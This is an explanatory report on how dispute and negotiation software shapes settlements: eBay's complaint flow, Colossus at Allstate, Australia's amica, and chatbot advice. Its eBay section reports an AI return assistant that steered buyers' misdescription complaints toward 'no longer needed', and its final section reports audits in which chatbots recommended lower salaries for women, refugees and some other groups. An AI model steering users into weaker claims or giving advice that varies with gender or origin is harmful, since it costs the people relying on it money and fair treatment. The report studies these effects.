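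### Choosing a category

In the 2014 version of the flow, a buyer first chose between two complaints: the item never arrived, or it didn't match the seller's description. Further questions narrowed the problem and asked what outcome the buyer wanted. eBay's policy excluded "buyer's remorse", where the buyer simply no longer wants the item.

The policy also limited a buyer's recovery to the price plus the original shipping. Del Duca and colleagues give the example of a phone whose faulty battery starts a fire and burns the buyer's family. eBay's process could refund the phone, but the buyer would have to seek any other compensation elsewhere, such as in court. They defend the limit on the grounds that it keeps the process fast and cheap.

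The buyer's choice of complaint determines what happens if the two sides can't agree. According to eDesk's guide for sellers, a seller must accept the return of a misdescribed item, even under a no-returns policy, and pay the postage. If the buyer has only changed their mind, the seller's own policy applies.

Suppose a jacket sells for $80 under a no-returns policy and arrives in the wrong colour. It is still worth $55 to the buyer, and the seller could resell it for $50 but would pay $10 to get it back. If the buyer reports it as not as described, a return costs the seller $40: the $80 refund plus $10 postage, less the $50 jacket. The seller would pay up to $40 to avoid the return, and the buyer would keep the jacket for a refund of at least $25, so any partial refund between those amounts suits both. If the buyer files the same complaint as a change of mind, the seller can refuse the return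 and has no financial reason to offer anything, so that range disappears before either side makes an offer.

In autumn 2026 eBay began replacing the list of return reasons with a chat. Morton (2026), in *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse*, collected complaints about it from eBay's community forum, the earliest from late September. INAD stands for "item not as described". One buyer had ordered a men's large jacket and received a women's large in a different model. The buyer chose "not as described", but none of the assistant's follow-up reasons applied, so the buyer picked the closest one, which was about fit. The seller, whose listing ruled out returns, declined, and eBay closed the case in the seller's favour.

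The same buyer then tried the assistant on a spray product. Under "The item isn't as described", it offered sensible reasons such as a defective nozzle, but also "No longer need it" and "Ordered the wrong size by mistake". Buyers who couldn't or didn't want to upload photos could press a button marked "Continue under seller's policy". When another forum member did so, the review page listed the return reason as "No longer needed". Morton points out that the button didn't clearly warn buyers that they might be giving up eBay's guarantee.

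These accounts come from a few forum members, and some buyers still saw the old form in November, so these accounts can't show how often the assistant misdirects a valid complaint. eBay could find out by comparing the share of returns it records as remorse among buyers who get the chat and buyers who get the old form. The button is worrying even without that figure, because buyers can easily see that it saves them work now but may not realize that it weakens their claim later.

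### Messages and replies

In the system that Rule's team built, buyers had to open a dispute by filling in forms instead of writing a message, and the software turned their answers into a polite statement of the problem. The seller was the first who could write freely. Rule explains that threads that began angrily usually stayed angry, and that sellers had more reason than buyers to be civil because bad ratings could cost them future sales.

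The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because people with worse problems probably write angrier messages and would be harder to satisfy anyway. The forms made insults impossible at the start, but they also made it hard to raise a problem that wasn't listed and left the seller to give the first account of the dispute in ordinary words. The jacket buyer had the same difficulty in 2026, when the return form didn't allow an explanation.

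A buyer accused of not paying had seven days to choose one of three replies: "I have already paid", "I would like to pay now", or "I do not want to pay". Paying or backing out took one click. Rule mentions that some buyers had a good reason not to pay, such as when the seller raised the shipping charge after the auction, but the menu had no reply for "I'll pay what we agreed". These buyers could explain their objection only in the messages that followed. The seller could end those messages at any point by giving the buyer a "strike", and too many strikes in a short time led to suspension.

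Buyers could appeal a strike. eBay automatically granted every first appeal without telling buyers, and first strikes accounted for 98 percent of appeals. This spared eBay's staff millions of reviews, but it made the threat of a strike weaker than it looked. A buyer who knew that the first appeal always succeeded would have had less reason to pay for something they didn't want.

The team also renamed the "Fraud alert" process "Item Not Received" and the "deadbeat bidder" process "Unpaid Item". Rule argues that the old names blamed one side before anyone had looked at the case, and that the new ones described a problem the two sides could fix. Forum members soon began using the new names, although this doesn't show that the change affected what they agreed to.

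### Deadlines and silence

In 2014 a buyer had 30 days from delivery to open a case. If the seller hadn't solved the problem within three business days, the buyer could ask eBay to decide. ChannelX's *3rd September eBay Money Back Guarantee policy changes* (2020) reports that eBay later cut the seller's time to respond from eight calendar days to three business days. The buyer's time to post an item back changed from 14 calendar days to ten business days, which is about the same.

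The three-day limit still applied in 2026. eBay tells sellers in Canada that they must accept the return of a faulty or misdescribed item within that time or offer "another reasonable solution". If a seller doesn't reply, eBay may refund the buyer at the seller's expense and let the buyer keep the item. eBay tells buyers in Ireland that if tracking shows a parcel they reported missing has reached their postcode, their request will close within 24 hours unless they ask eBay to step in.

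| Who does nothing | What happens | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, after a return request for a misdescribed item | eBay may refund the buyer, charge the seller and let the buyer keep the item | 2026 |
| Seller, after agreeing to a refund | eBay pays the refund for the seller after two business days | 2026 |
| Buyer, after tracking shows that a missing parcel has arrived | The request closes within 24 hours | 2025 |
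| Buyer, after a seller reports an unpaid item | The seller may give the buyer a strike | 2014 |

These defaults affect even people who aren't swayed by a ticked box. In the jacket example, a return costs the seller $40, but not replying could cost $80, because the buyer might keep both the jacket and the money. A seller who reads the notice therefore has a strong reason to reply, but one who is in hospital for a week can lose the full $80 without having disputed anything.

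The closing rule for missing parcels puts the burden on the buyer. Closing the case saves everyone time if the parcel did arrive, but a buyer whose parcel was left by a courier at the wrong house in the same postcode has a day to notice the email and object.

### When eBay decides

Rule's team designed the process so that either side could stop negotiating and move to the next stage. The last stage was a decision by eBay or its payment company, PayPal. The team had considered leaving the outcome entirely to the parties, but then a seller who had sent the wrong laptop would already have the money and could refuse to talk.

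eBay's decision is much less flexible than a deal between the parties. In 2014 its staff decided whether the case qualified for a full refund, usually within 48 hours. eBay gave the same usual time to buyers in Britain in 2024 and allowed them 30 days to appeal with new information. A buyer and seller can agree that a scratched lamp deserves $15 off, but someone who asks eBay to step in should expect a decision about the whole price.

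Knowing what happens once eBay steps in changes what people accept beforehand. In 2024 eBay told sellers in Singapore who ship abroad that once it steps in, they can't deduct anything from the refund if the item comes back used or damaged. If the seller of the $80 jacket expects it to come back worn and worth only $20, a return costs $70 instead of $40. The seller would then agree to a much larger partial refund, even if the buyer never mentions escalating the case.

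eBay tells sellers in Australia that it may hold the disputed amount until the case ends, which makes delay less useful to them. The hold protects a buyer whose seller might disappear, but it can leave an honest small seller short of money to buy stock.

### Sellers' complaints of bias

Sellers have long accused eBay of siding with buyers. Rule acknowledges that users rarely see the company as impartial, partly because it also sets fees, ranks listings and suspends accounts. Some complaints were about eBay's own income. Before the redesign, a seller whose buyer never paid could reclaim eBay's fee only by meeting a series of deadlines. Sellers thought they were likely to miss one because the deadlines were hidden, and eBay kept the fee when they did. Hundreds of sellers complained about the process at a company conference in 2004.

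Some car buyers admitted that a car was as described but threatened a bad rating unless the seller gave them something extra. A dealer who sold ten cars a month could lose more than $1,000 in sales from one prominent bad rating, while the buyer had little to lose from a bad rating in return, so sellers usually gave in. eBay responded by letting outside reviewers remove unjustified ratings from a seller's score, for a filing fee of $130. The fee was low compared with a $1,000 loss but too high for someone selling a $50 radio.

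eBay's case for helping buyers is that sellers start with an advantage. Rule describes them as repeat players with more resources, who have usually been paid before the dispute begins. The argument is convincing for a shop with thousands of sales. It is less convincing for someone clearing out a wardrobe, who faces the same three-day deadline and may be up against a buyer who has filed many claims. Refund rates alone can't settle the question, since a high rate could mean either that eBay favours buyers or that many sellers misdescribe their goods.

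### What buyers did after a dispute

Rule had to justify the cost of all this to executives who cared mainly about profit. He didn't trust satisfaction surveys, because people who won were satisfied and people who lost weren't, and the company could raise the scores just by paying more claims. So his team looked at what buyers did after their disputes. Rule published the results in 2012 in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*.

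The team took several hundred thousand buyers who were active in one month and split them by whether they had filed a dispute that month. For each buyer, they calculated an activity ratio by dividing total payments in the three months afterwards by total payments in the three months before. A buyer who spent $300 before and $342 after would have a ratio of 114 percent.

| Buyers | Activity ratio |
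|---|---|
| Filed no dispute | About 108% |
| Filed a dispute | About 114% |
| Filed and won outright | About 114% |
| Filed and settled amicably with the seller | About 117% |

Even buyers whom eBay found to be at fault increased their spending more than buyers who had never complained, though Rule and his colleagues had expected losers to spend less. The only exceptions were buyers whose cases took more than six weeks. They made up fewer than 1 percent of the accounts, and their ratio fell below that of people with no dispute. The benefit also disappeared when buyers went to their credit card company instead of using eBay's process.

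Rule argues that buyers learn from a dispute that the site will help them, so they trust it more. He calls the comparison a backward-looking A/B test, but buyers weren't randomly assigned to have disputes, and his own footnote explains that an A/B test assigns people at random. New customers, for instance, may be more likely both to run into their first problem and to be spending more each month. The effect was much stronger for first disputes, which fits that explanation as well as Rule's. He found the same pattern among people who spent $100 a month and people who spent over $1,000, so it wasn't limited to heavy or light spenders.

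Even if the disputes did cause the extra spending, this would measure a benefit to the platform. Rule chose total payments because the company could convert them directly into profit. Suppose the jacket buyer accepts a $5 refund because the complaint went in under the wrong heading, when a correct complaint would have brought at least $25. If the buyer likes the quick resolution and keeps shopping, the activity ratio goes up. The calculation also leaves out the sellers' side of the deal.

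The results also suggest that a company judging its process by this ratio would work on speed before accuracy. Losing a case affected later spending less than waiting too long for a result. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts*, Rule says that eBay's users would rather lose quickly than win slowly, and that "slowly" meant 12 days.

No published experiment seems to isolate how a dispute menu, or the rule for people who don't reply, affects the terms people agree to. eBay tested its prototypes by watching through a one-way mirror as outsiders used them, but the aim was to find confusing words and links. It also changed the listing form so that sellers had to state their return terms in more detail, and disputes about returns fell by almost 30 percent in the next quarter. That figure only compares the number of disputes before and after the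 change, so it doesn't show whether buyers got better terms or just gave up sooner.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary sales. Kuno (2026), in *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining*, notes that there is little empirical work on the design of bargaining procedures. He used data on second-hand iPhones from the Japanese marketplace Mercari to simulate a rule that stops buyers from looking at other sellers while they bargain. The platform gained about 28 yen per listing and sellers gained on average, but buyers lost because sellers raised their list prices. The amounts are uncertain because they come from an economic model, but the result shows how a bargaining rule can change prices without setting them, and how a platform can profit from a change that hurts buyers.

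### Offers that split the difference

eBay also has a tool for haggling before a sale, called Best Offer, which has left a far better record of how people respond to particular figures. The seller posts a list price, each side can make up to three offers, and the other side has 48 hours to answer each one. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, examined almost 7 million of these exchanges from June 2012 to May 2013, all with at least three offers.

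They measured how far each new offer moved towards the other side:

Concession = (new offer − own last offer) / (other side's last offer − own last offer)

If a seller asks $200, the buyer offers $160 and the seller comes down to $180, the seller has conceded $20 of the $40 gap, a concession of 0.5. About 12 percent of offers split the difference in this way, far more than fell at nearby values.

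These midpoint offers were also more likely to succeed. The other side accepted about 20 percent of all offers, and an offer at the midpoint was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than its size alone would predict. A buyer was more likely to accept $180, the midpoint, than a slightly lower price such as $179, even though the lower price is better for the buyer. In negotiations over insurance injury claims, the advantage was 22 percentage points. *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the published version, adds that midpoint offers are less likely to make the other side walk away.

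These offers weren't randomly assigned, so people who split the difference may also be easier to deal with in other ways, though it is hard to see why that would produce a jump at exactly one half. Keniston and colleagues think people treat the midpoint as fair because each side has just rejected the other's last offer, so the gap between the two looks like the amount left to share. As the bicycle sale showed, though, the midpoint of two offers needn't split the surplus equally.

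Buyers and sellers can therefore influence the price somewhat by moving the midpoint. Buyers can lower it with a lower first offer, and sellers can raise it with a higher list price, especially since many buyers open at exactly half of the list price. But sellers were less likely to split the difference when the buyer's first offer was a very small fraction of the list price. Many deals are also reached before either side can split the difference. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, a study of more than 25 million Best Offer listings, found that a third of the interactions ended in immediate agreement.

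Software could use this tendency by advising one side on its opening figure, or by showing both sides a button that splits the difference. Partial refunds would be an obvious place for such a button. If the seller offered $10 back on the jacket, the button would show $35 if the buyer had asked for $60, but $30 if the buyer had asked for only $50.

### From eBay to the courts

After leaving eBay in 2011, Rule co-founded Modria, which sold a similar system to other organisations. Tyler Technologies, a software company that works with courts, bought Modria in 2017. Tyler's brochure for Modria lists four stages: the software diagnoses the problem, the parties negotiate online, a mediator joins if they need one, and the case then goes to someone who can decide it. eBay's design has the same stages except for the mediator. Rule told Pew that the design needed changes for courts because court users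 may lack a computer or find it hard to write, and because a dispute with a landlord is more complicated than one over a missing parcel.

Ignoring a complaint also has different consequences in court than on eBay, where a seller who doesn't respond may have to refund an individual buyer. When a defendant, often someone who owes money, doesn't reply to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment without hearing the defendant's side. A system that gets more defendants to respond could therefore change many outcomes.

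Some evidence suggests that online systems do this. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Can Make Local Courts More Efficient* (2019) reports that 76 percent of small claims handled online in Franklin County, Ohio, ended in agreement, compared with 42 percent of similar cases handled offline. More generally, small claims in which defendants could negotiate online had significantly lower default rates than similar cases that weren't eligible. The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms* (2022) reports that default judgments in one court's tax cases fell from 54 to 44 percent after online negotiation began. Courts buy these systems from several suppliers, so the results are evidence about online negotiation generally rather than a test of Modria.

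Some of the gap in Franklin County may arise because people willing to log in and negotiate are probably more willing to settle. This is less of a problem for the comparison with ineligible cases, but the two groups could still differ in other ways. In San Joaquin County, California, the system resolved about 90 percent of the 6,287 traffic cases that entered it in 2021, but that figure has no comparison group.

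These rates don't measure the terms people agree to. Suppose a defendant is sued for $900 and has a good defence to $400 of it. If the defendant ignores the case, the court may order payment of the full $900. If the defendant logs in, sees only a menu of instalment plans and agrees to pay $900 over a year, the court records one more settlement and one fewer default, but the defendant has only gained time to pay and still owes the disputed $400.

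## Software that proposes a settlement figure

eBay's software limits the complaints a buyer can choose and the time a seller has to reply, but it leaves the size of a partial refund to them. Other programs work out a figure and leave a person to accept or reject it. With Colossus, a program for insurers, that person is the insurer's employee, and the injured claimant never sees the figure. The Australian service amica shows its figure to both halves of a separating couple. A chatbot gives one to whoever asks.

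### How Colossus values an injury

Insurers use Colossus mainly for injuries from car accidents. Romano and Hunter (2012), in *Low Ball*, trace it to an Australian insurer that was losing money in 1988 and wanted to pay less on claims. Romano had been the top Colossus expert at Allstate, a large American insurer, before he joined the Consumer Federation of America, which published the report. He knew the program well but was also campaigning against the way insurers used it.

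The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) includes a detailed official account, in an agreement that Allstate signed with state regulators. The program works in four steps:

1. An adjuster, the employee who handles the claim, enters the injuries, treatment and prognosis. The program has about 600 injury profiles.
2. About 10,000 rules convert these entries into severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands.
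3. A curve for the local region converts the points into a dollar range for "general damages", which cover pain and other harm that doesn't come with a bill.
4. The program adds medical bills and lost wages, then subtracts any share of the blame that the adjuster assigns to the claimant.

Suppose a whiplash injury is worth $8,000 to $10,000 on the curve, the claimant also has $3,000 in medical bills, and the adjuster considers the claimant 10 percent to blame for the accident. Colossus then recommends a settlement between $9,900 and $11,700.

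The adjuster's entries can matter as much as the rules. Romano and Hunter give the example of a patient whose radiologist and neurologist both diagnose a herniated disc. An adjuster who finds no mention of a compressed spine might enter a soft-tissue injury, which produces a much lower range. An adjuster can also record that an injury has healed when the medical records suggest it needs more treatment. Claimants can't correct these entries if they don't know about them.

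At Allstate, an evaluation consultant, who was an experienced employee, then discussed the claim with the adjuster and set a negotiating range. They considered Colossus's figure, among other things. Allstate settled more than 90 percent of its Colossus claims within the consultant's range. The consultants may have predicted settlements well, or adjusters may rarely have agreed to pay more than the range allowed.

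Colossus's figure influences the most that the insurer's adjuster is willing to pay. It can't anchor the claimant directly, because the claimant sees only the offer.

### Tuning the output

An insurer can change what Colossus recommends without touching the medical rules. It does this by "tuning" the curve that converts points into dollars, using claims it has recently settled. By 2010 Allstate had 119 tuning regions and reviewed them every 12 to 18 months. The main measure is the payment rate:

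Payment rate = total paid on a group of claims / total that Colossus recommended for them

An insurer that wants recommendations to match its past payments aims for a rate of 1. If it aims for 1.25 instead, recommendations fall to 80 percent of what it used to pay. In the whiplash example, general damages fall to between $6,400 and $8,000, and the full range becomes $8,460 to $9,900, with the old minimum as its new maximum. If the adjuster sticks to the range, a claimant who would accept $9,000 can still settle, but for no more than $9,900, while one who won't take less than $10,500 now has to sue or give up.

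Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), which sold Colossus, knew that insurers could use it this way. When lawyers in a class action asked how an insurer could save 15 percent, CSC's director of Colossus services testified that the insurer could potentially do so by adjusting the software's tuning. He also said that a number of customers had saved about 19 or 19.8 percent on average. A CSC presentation listed "Lowers indemnity payouts" first among the things Colossus "really" does.

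This is good evidence of what CSC was selling, but it doesn't show that claimants received less than they should have. An insurer that had been overpaying could also save 20 percent, and a vendor has reason to advertise its best results.

The curve also depends on which past claims are included. Romano and Hunter object that some insurers leave out jury verdicts, which the two consider the ultimate test of what a claim is worth. An insurer could reply that the few cases that reach a jury are unusual. But settlements aren't neutral either, because they reflect what claimants were willing to accept, including people who didn't know what their injuries were worth.

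Even tuning that aims for a rate of 1 can push payments down. According to Romano and Hunter, insurers compare what they paid with the top of the recommended range. If adjusters treat the top as a ceiling, their average payment will be below it. Say they average 95 percent of a $10,000 maximum. The next tuning lowers the maximum to $9,500, and if adjusters again pay 5 percent less, the following tuning lowers it to $9,025. Claimants who hold out for more push the maximum back up. The messages about past settlements described in Cybersettle's patent carry a similar risk.

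### What regulators found at Allstate

Allstate introduced Colossus in 1995 and 1996, while it was redesigning its claims process with the consulting firm McKinsey. Allstate's injury payments had been rising faster than inflation and faster than the industry's. In a slide about the redesign, McKinsey wrote, "Allstate gains, others must lose".

In March 2009, regulators led by Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began examining how Allstate handled injury claims. Their examiner spent more than 8,500 hours, interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees and received data on nearly two million claims. Steve Nachman of New York's insurance department told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that the claims software had been a "black box to regulators". The regulators found irregularities but no systemic underpayment.

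The irregularities mostly concerned tuning. According to CLM, a publication for claims professionals, Nachman said Allstate hadn't tuned the program consistently across regions. ProgramBusiness' *Allstate Agrees to Pay $10M to States in Claims Handling Settlement* reports that the examiners found "too much subjectivity" in the choice of past claims. The agreement records no evidence of impropriety in any particular choice. Inconsistent tuning could still have left claimants in some regions worse off than those with the same injuries elsewhere.

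The regulators had planned for a possible review of individual claim files but decided they didn't need one, which makes their finding less reassuring. Payment data can show how closely settlements followed Colossus's recommendations, but not whether an adjuster entered a herniated disc as whiplash. Romano also says the examiners never contacted him. His list of ways to lower offers shows what an insurer can do, but not how often Allstate did it.

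### What the 2010 settlement changed

Insurance Journal (2010) reported that Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states without admitting wrongdoing. The money was mainly for training regulators to monitor claims software, and none of it went to claimants.

Allstate also agreed to aim for a payment rate as close to 1 as possible, and generally to adjust the curve if the rate fell below 0.98 or rose above 1.02. A target of 1.25 would break this rule. Staff could remove an unusually high or low payment from the tuning data only if a factor Colossus doesn't consider had significantly affected it. Allstate could no longer reward adjusters for settling above or below the recommended value, so adjusters had less reason to treat the top of the range as a ceiling. Regulators were to check compliance every year until the agreement expired at the end of 2015.

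Romano and Hunter argue that the tuning rules changed little in practice. They point out that the ban on incentives didn't cover the adjusters' superiors, many of whom could earn bonuses. They also criticise the regulators for not examining data entry, although the agreement required Allstate's internal auditors to check that staff had entered data accurately.

The agreement gave claimants very little information. Automotive Fleet's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Settlement Over Claims Handling* reports that New York's insurance superintendent promised consumers the right to the information they needed to understand how Allstate evaluated their claims. Allstate agreed to send a notice explaining that its staff may use Colossus, that the program takes into account the injury, treatment and prognosis, and that its recommendation is only one factor among many. Claimants can phone with questions,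 but the notice doesn't include the recommended range or the adjuster's entries.

Romano and Hunter wanted insurers to give claimants the full report that Colossus generates. Insurers would understandably object that the report would reveal roughly how much they were prepared to pay, but they could disclose the adjuster's entries without the dollar range. The patient with the herniated disc could then spot the mistake and send the neurologist's report.

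### How amica suggests a split

Australia's legal aid commissions launched amica in June 2020, with federal funding, to help separating couples divide their property and arrange care for their children. It uses AI only for the property division. Each partner enters details such as income, assets, debts, pension savings, the length of the relationship and who looks after the children. They can upload supporting documents, and both must agree on statements about what they own and what each contributed.

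The software then suggests how to divide the total. A sample screen in amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property* shows a user receiving 45 percent ($450,000) and a former partner, Sam, receiving 55 percent ($550,000).

The people behind amica have described the basis for its suggestions in different ways. Gabrielle Canny, who directed the project, lists the couple's circumstances, the agreements that similar couples commonly reach and the way courts generally handle such disputes (*Can AI help resolve family law disputes?*, 2021). The sample screen refers instead to how lawyers would handle the case. Jake Bonnici, whose commission runs the service, said in 2024 that it draws on family court decisions (Dudley-Nicholson, *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce*).

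All of these may feed into the figure, but each could lead to a different split. If parents who gave up work to raise children have often accepted less than a court would have awarded, a figure based on past agreements will give them a lower share than one based on past judgments. Users can't tell how much weight the software gives each input. Gizmodo Australia complained that amica's site barely described how the system worked.

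Users can accept the suggestion by pressing a button, but to propose a different split they must explain their reasons to their former partner. Writing a paragraph is a small effort when $50,000 is at stake, but asking an ex for more than the government's software presents as fair could feel like starting a fight. Both partners also see the same suggestion, which makes it an obvious focal point for agreement.

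Couples can't finalise an agreement on amica if it is 20 percent or more away from the suggested division. If this means percentage points, a couple with a suggested split of 70–30 could settle on 55–45 but not on 50–50. The couple could still hire lawyers, but avoiding that cost is one of the main reasons for using amica.

The limit exists partly to protect people with less bargaining power. *Increasing Access to Equitable Justice with Amica, South Australia's Government Platform* (Dailey, 2025) gives an 80–20 split as an example of what it prevents. The limit protects them only if the suggestion is reasonable. Bonnici says a family lawyer checks the results for errors and bias, and that the service tells both partners within a couple of days if a calculation looks wrong. Couples who want a binding court order also need a court to approve their agreement.

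### Who can use amica, and whether they follow it

amica's *Common questions* tells people not to use the service if they think they may be experiencing family violence. It is also unsuitable for couples with existing court orders, ongoing cases or complicated affairs. Barrie (2022), in *Should I use Amica for my Family Law Matter?*, gives a longer list, which includes couples who dispute what property they should divide and people whose visa depends on the relationship. Some of these conditions may have changed since.

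The screening depends heavily on users' own answers to a few questions. This works for someone who doesn't realise that a visa complicates the case, but less well for someone whose partner is pressuring them to sign up. The software also blocks abusive messages and warns users about pressure to settle on unfair terms, but the message filter doesn't catch pressure applied in person.

In January 2023 the government added amica one, which a person can use without involving their former partner. According to Law Handbook SA, the user enters their own finances and an estimate of the partner's, and receives a suggested division. People who can't safely negotiate with their former partner can use it to get some idea of what to expect. But the partner can't correct the estimate, so the user could begin negotiating with a firm expectation based on wrong figures.

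The operator's published totals for amica don't show how many couples followed its suggestion, although the service could presumably count them, since users press a button to accept. In its first six months, amica made more than 500 suggestions and couples finalised more than 220 property agreements, but some of those couples may have agreed on a different split, and others may still have been negotiating. By August 2024, couples had used the service for 2,200 property divisions.

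Even a high adoption rate wouldn't show how much amica steers people, because many couples might have chosen nearly the same split without it. In the laboratory experiment where a computer suggested random divisions of $2, agreements shifted by a little under a fifth as much as the suggestions did. If separating couples responded to the same degree, raising one partner's suggested share of $1 million by five percentage points would give that partner about $9,000 more. The real effect could be smaller, because couples have much more at stake than students dividing $2, or larger, because amica presents its figure as fair.

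### Chatbots as private advisers

A person can describe a dispute to a chatbot and get a settlement figure without involving the other side or agreeing with them on the facts. Nobody else in the case needs to know about the figure, and the person's own lawyer may find out only when their client turns down an offer.

Some lawyers say this makes cases harder to settle. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports complaints that clients arrive with unrealistic expectations and inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and second-guess their lawyers more often. In *Why advisers must warn divorcing clients about AI-generated assumptions*, the divorce lawyer Simon Bassett (2026) accepts that AI can be a useful starting point for research, but wants advisers to challenge what clients take from it because family law rarely gives clear-cut answers. The Family Mediation Council,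 which sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales, has also warned couples not to rely on AI for divorce decisions (Family Law, *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI*).

This is professional testimony and doesn't measure any effect. Lawyers and mediators see many cases and know how they usually end, so their impression deserves some weight. But they notice when a client argues, and may never learn that another client accepted a sensible offer after asking a chatbot. They also compete with chatbots for work, and some clients may be right to second-guess them.

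Inflated expectations could plausibly block settlements. Suppose both sides in a lawsuit expect the court to award $60,000, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. The claimant will accept $50,000 or more, and the defendant will pay up to $70,000. If a chatbot persuades the claimant to expect $85,000, the claimant will insist on at least $75,000, which is more than the defendant will pay.

If the chatbot's figure is $75,000 instead, the claimant will accept $65,000. The parties can still settle, probably for more than before. The same kind of advice can therefore get some claimants more money and prevent others from settling, and lawyers are more likely to remember the deals that collapsed. A chatbot could also help people settle by lowering expectations that were too high.

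The figure a chatbot proposes depends heavily on what the user tells it. Someone going through a divorce may describe years of childcare in detail and forget to mention an inheritance, while their former partner tells another chatbot about the inheritance and leaves out the childcare. Each figure could be reasonable given the one-sided account it was based on, but the two could be far apart. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to record the figures chatbots give each side, as audits of salary advice have done for pay. They would then need to test whether those figures change what people agree to.

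### Control of the figure and the chance to correct it

| | Colossus at Allstate | amica | Private chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the figure | The insurer, through its entries and tuning | The operator designs the calculation and the couple supply the facts | The developer builds the model and the user supplies the facts |
| Who sees it | The insurer's staff | Both partners, or only the user in amica one | The user, and anyone the user shows |
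| What people can challenge | The offer, but not entries they can't see | The facts and the split, but not the weights behind it | The answer, by asking more questions or checking with a lawyer |

Colossus has the largest imbalance, because the insurer controls the figure and the claimant doesn't see it. A claimant can reject the offer and send more medical evidence, but has to guess which entry was wrong. Having a human adjuster approve the figure doesn't help the claimant much, since the adjuster works for the insurer.

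amica makes factual mistakes easier to catch. If Sam leaves out a savings account, the former partner may notice before the software suggests a split. But if the software consistently undervalues childcare, couples will find that hard to detect, because each couple sees only its own result. The operator could check for it by comparing suggestions with court decisions in similar cases.

Chatbot users can ask for reasons and look up the cases the chatbot cites, but a convincing explanation may not reveal how the model arrived at its number. The other side can't challenge the figure unless the user mentions it. A couple could reduce this problem by agreeing on a list of assets and asking the chatbot together how to divide them, although it might still be wrong about the law.

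## What chatbots tell people to ask for in salary talks

A job candidate who asks a chatbot what salary to request can't tell from the answer whether it would have told someone else to ask for more. Three teams of researchers have tested this by sending chatbots the same salary question thousands of times and changing only who seems to be asking.

### How a name-swap audit works

The method is older than chatbots. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study of hiring discrimination in which they answered job advertisements with résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. An audit of a language model has the same design:

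1. The researchers write a request that includes the facts that should affect the answer, such as the job, the city and the candidate's experience.
2. They make copies that differ only in a cue to who the person is, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated gender.
3. They send each copy many times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.
4. They compare the average answers.

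If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the cue caused the difference. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) used the method in *What's in a Name?* to study advice about other people. In one scenario, a user asks what to offer first for a bicycle from a named seller. GPT-4 suggested lower offers when the seller had a name that Americans associate with women or with Black people. The gaps almost disappeared when the request also gave the bicycle's estimated value.

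Including a number in the request also removed the gap in most of the other scenarios. In the job-offer scenario, however, that number was the candidate's previous salary. If her last employer underpaid her, advice based on that salary could leave her underpaid in her next job too.

### The two earlier salary audits

Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, asked four versions of ChatGPT for an opening salary figure for an imaginary recent graduate about to join Google in the San Francisco Bay Area. Across 395,200 queries, they varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject. They also varied whether the graduate was asking what to request or the hiring manager was asking what to offer.

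When the graduate asked, all four versions recommended more for "he/him" than for "she/her". The average gaps ranged from $783 to $1,324, or about 1 percent of the salary. When the hiring manager asked, none of the versions showed a significant difference between "he" and "she", and two recommended slightly more for "she".

Even when prompts were written in the graduate's voice, graduates who gave their pronouns as "she/her" got higher average figures than those who gave none, so the pattern wasn't a simple penalty for being a woman. That difference was significant in only two versions, however. The largest pronoun gap, $3,936, was between "they/them" and no pronouns.

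Other details changed the recommended salary much more than gender did. GPT-4o recommended asking for at least $12,000 more on average than GPT-4 did. At the time, ChatGPT switched people who had used up their quota to an older model that recommended far less, so running out of messages could lower a candidate's recommended salary by more than stating her gender. Naming Hogwarts, the fictional wizardry school, as the graduate's university raised the recommendation by about $1,400 compared with naming none, which is hard to explain as an estimate of the graduate's value to Google.

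The salary ChatGPT recommended also depended on which side was asking. The oldest version gave the graduate a figure that was on average $4,321 higher than the manager's. With GPT-4 the difference was $22,907, so two people who both followed ChatGPT's advice could start much further apart than with the oldest version.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) asked four models from different companies what salary a junior or senior "specialist" in Denver should request in each of five fields. The user stated a sex, an ethnicity or a migrant status, or gave no such information. Of 400 comparisons between these users, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5 percent threshold. Some recommendations for women were substantially lower than those for men, and refugees mostly got lower figures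 than expatriates.

They then compared a "male Asian expatriate" with a "female Hispanic refugee", an extreme case deliberately built from the traits with the highest and lowest average figures. The man got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 tests.

The same team had also told the models to answer exam questions as people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant statuses. Only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference in accuracy. A developer who checked only exam scores would have concluded that these traits hardly affected the models' answers.

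### A salary gap in four newer models

In the most recent of the three audits, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), Born, Curhan and Bowles based the requests in their first study on what professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. Each request stated the user's gender, age (35 or 45) and job (one of three in management or consulting), but little else, which left a lot of room for different advice. Across 6,000 open-ended queries, a GPT model recommended higher salaries for men in all six combinations of age and job, by an average of $2,408.

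The second study was a stricter test because the researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models and signalled gender only through first names and matching pronouns. They used only stereotypically White names to keep race from affecting the comparison. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915.

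The gap averaged $5,820 across the four models, but Born and colleagues play this figure down because it depends heavily on how the models are weighted. With equal weights, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cut the average to about $2,500. Job seekers also don't use the four models equally, so $5,820 isn't an estimate of what a typical woman loses. The fact that all four gaps were in the same direction is more informative.

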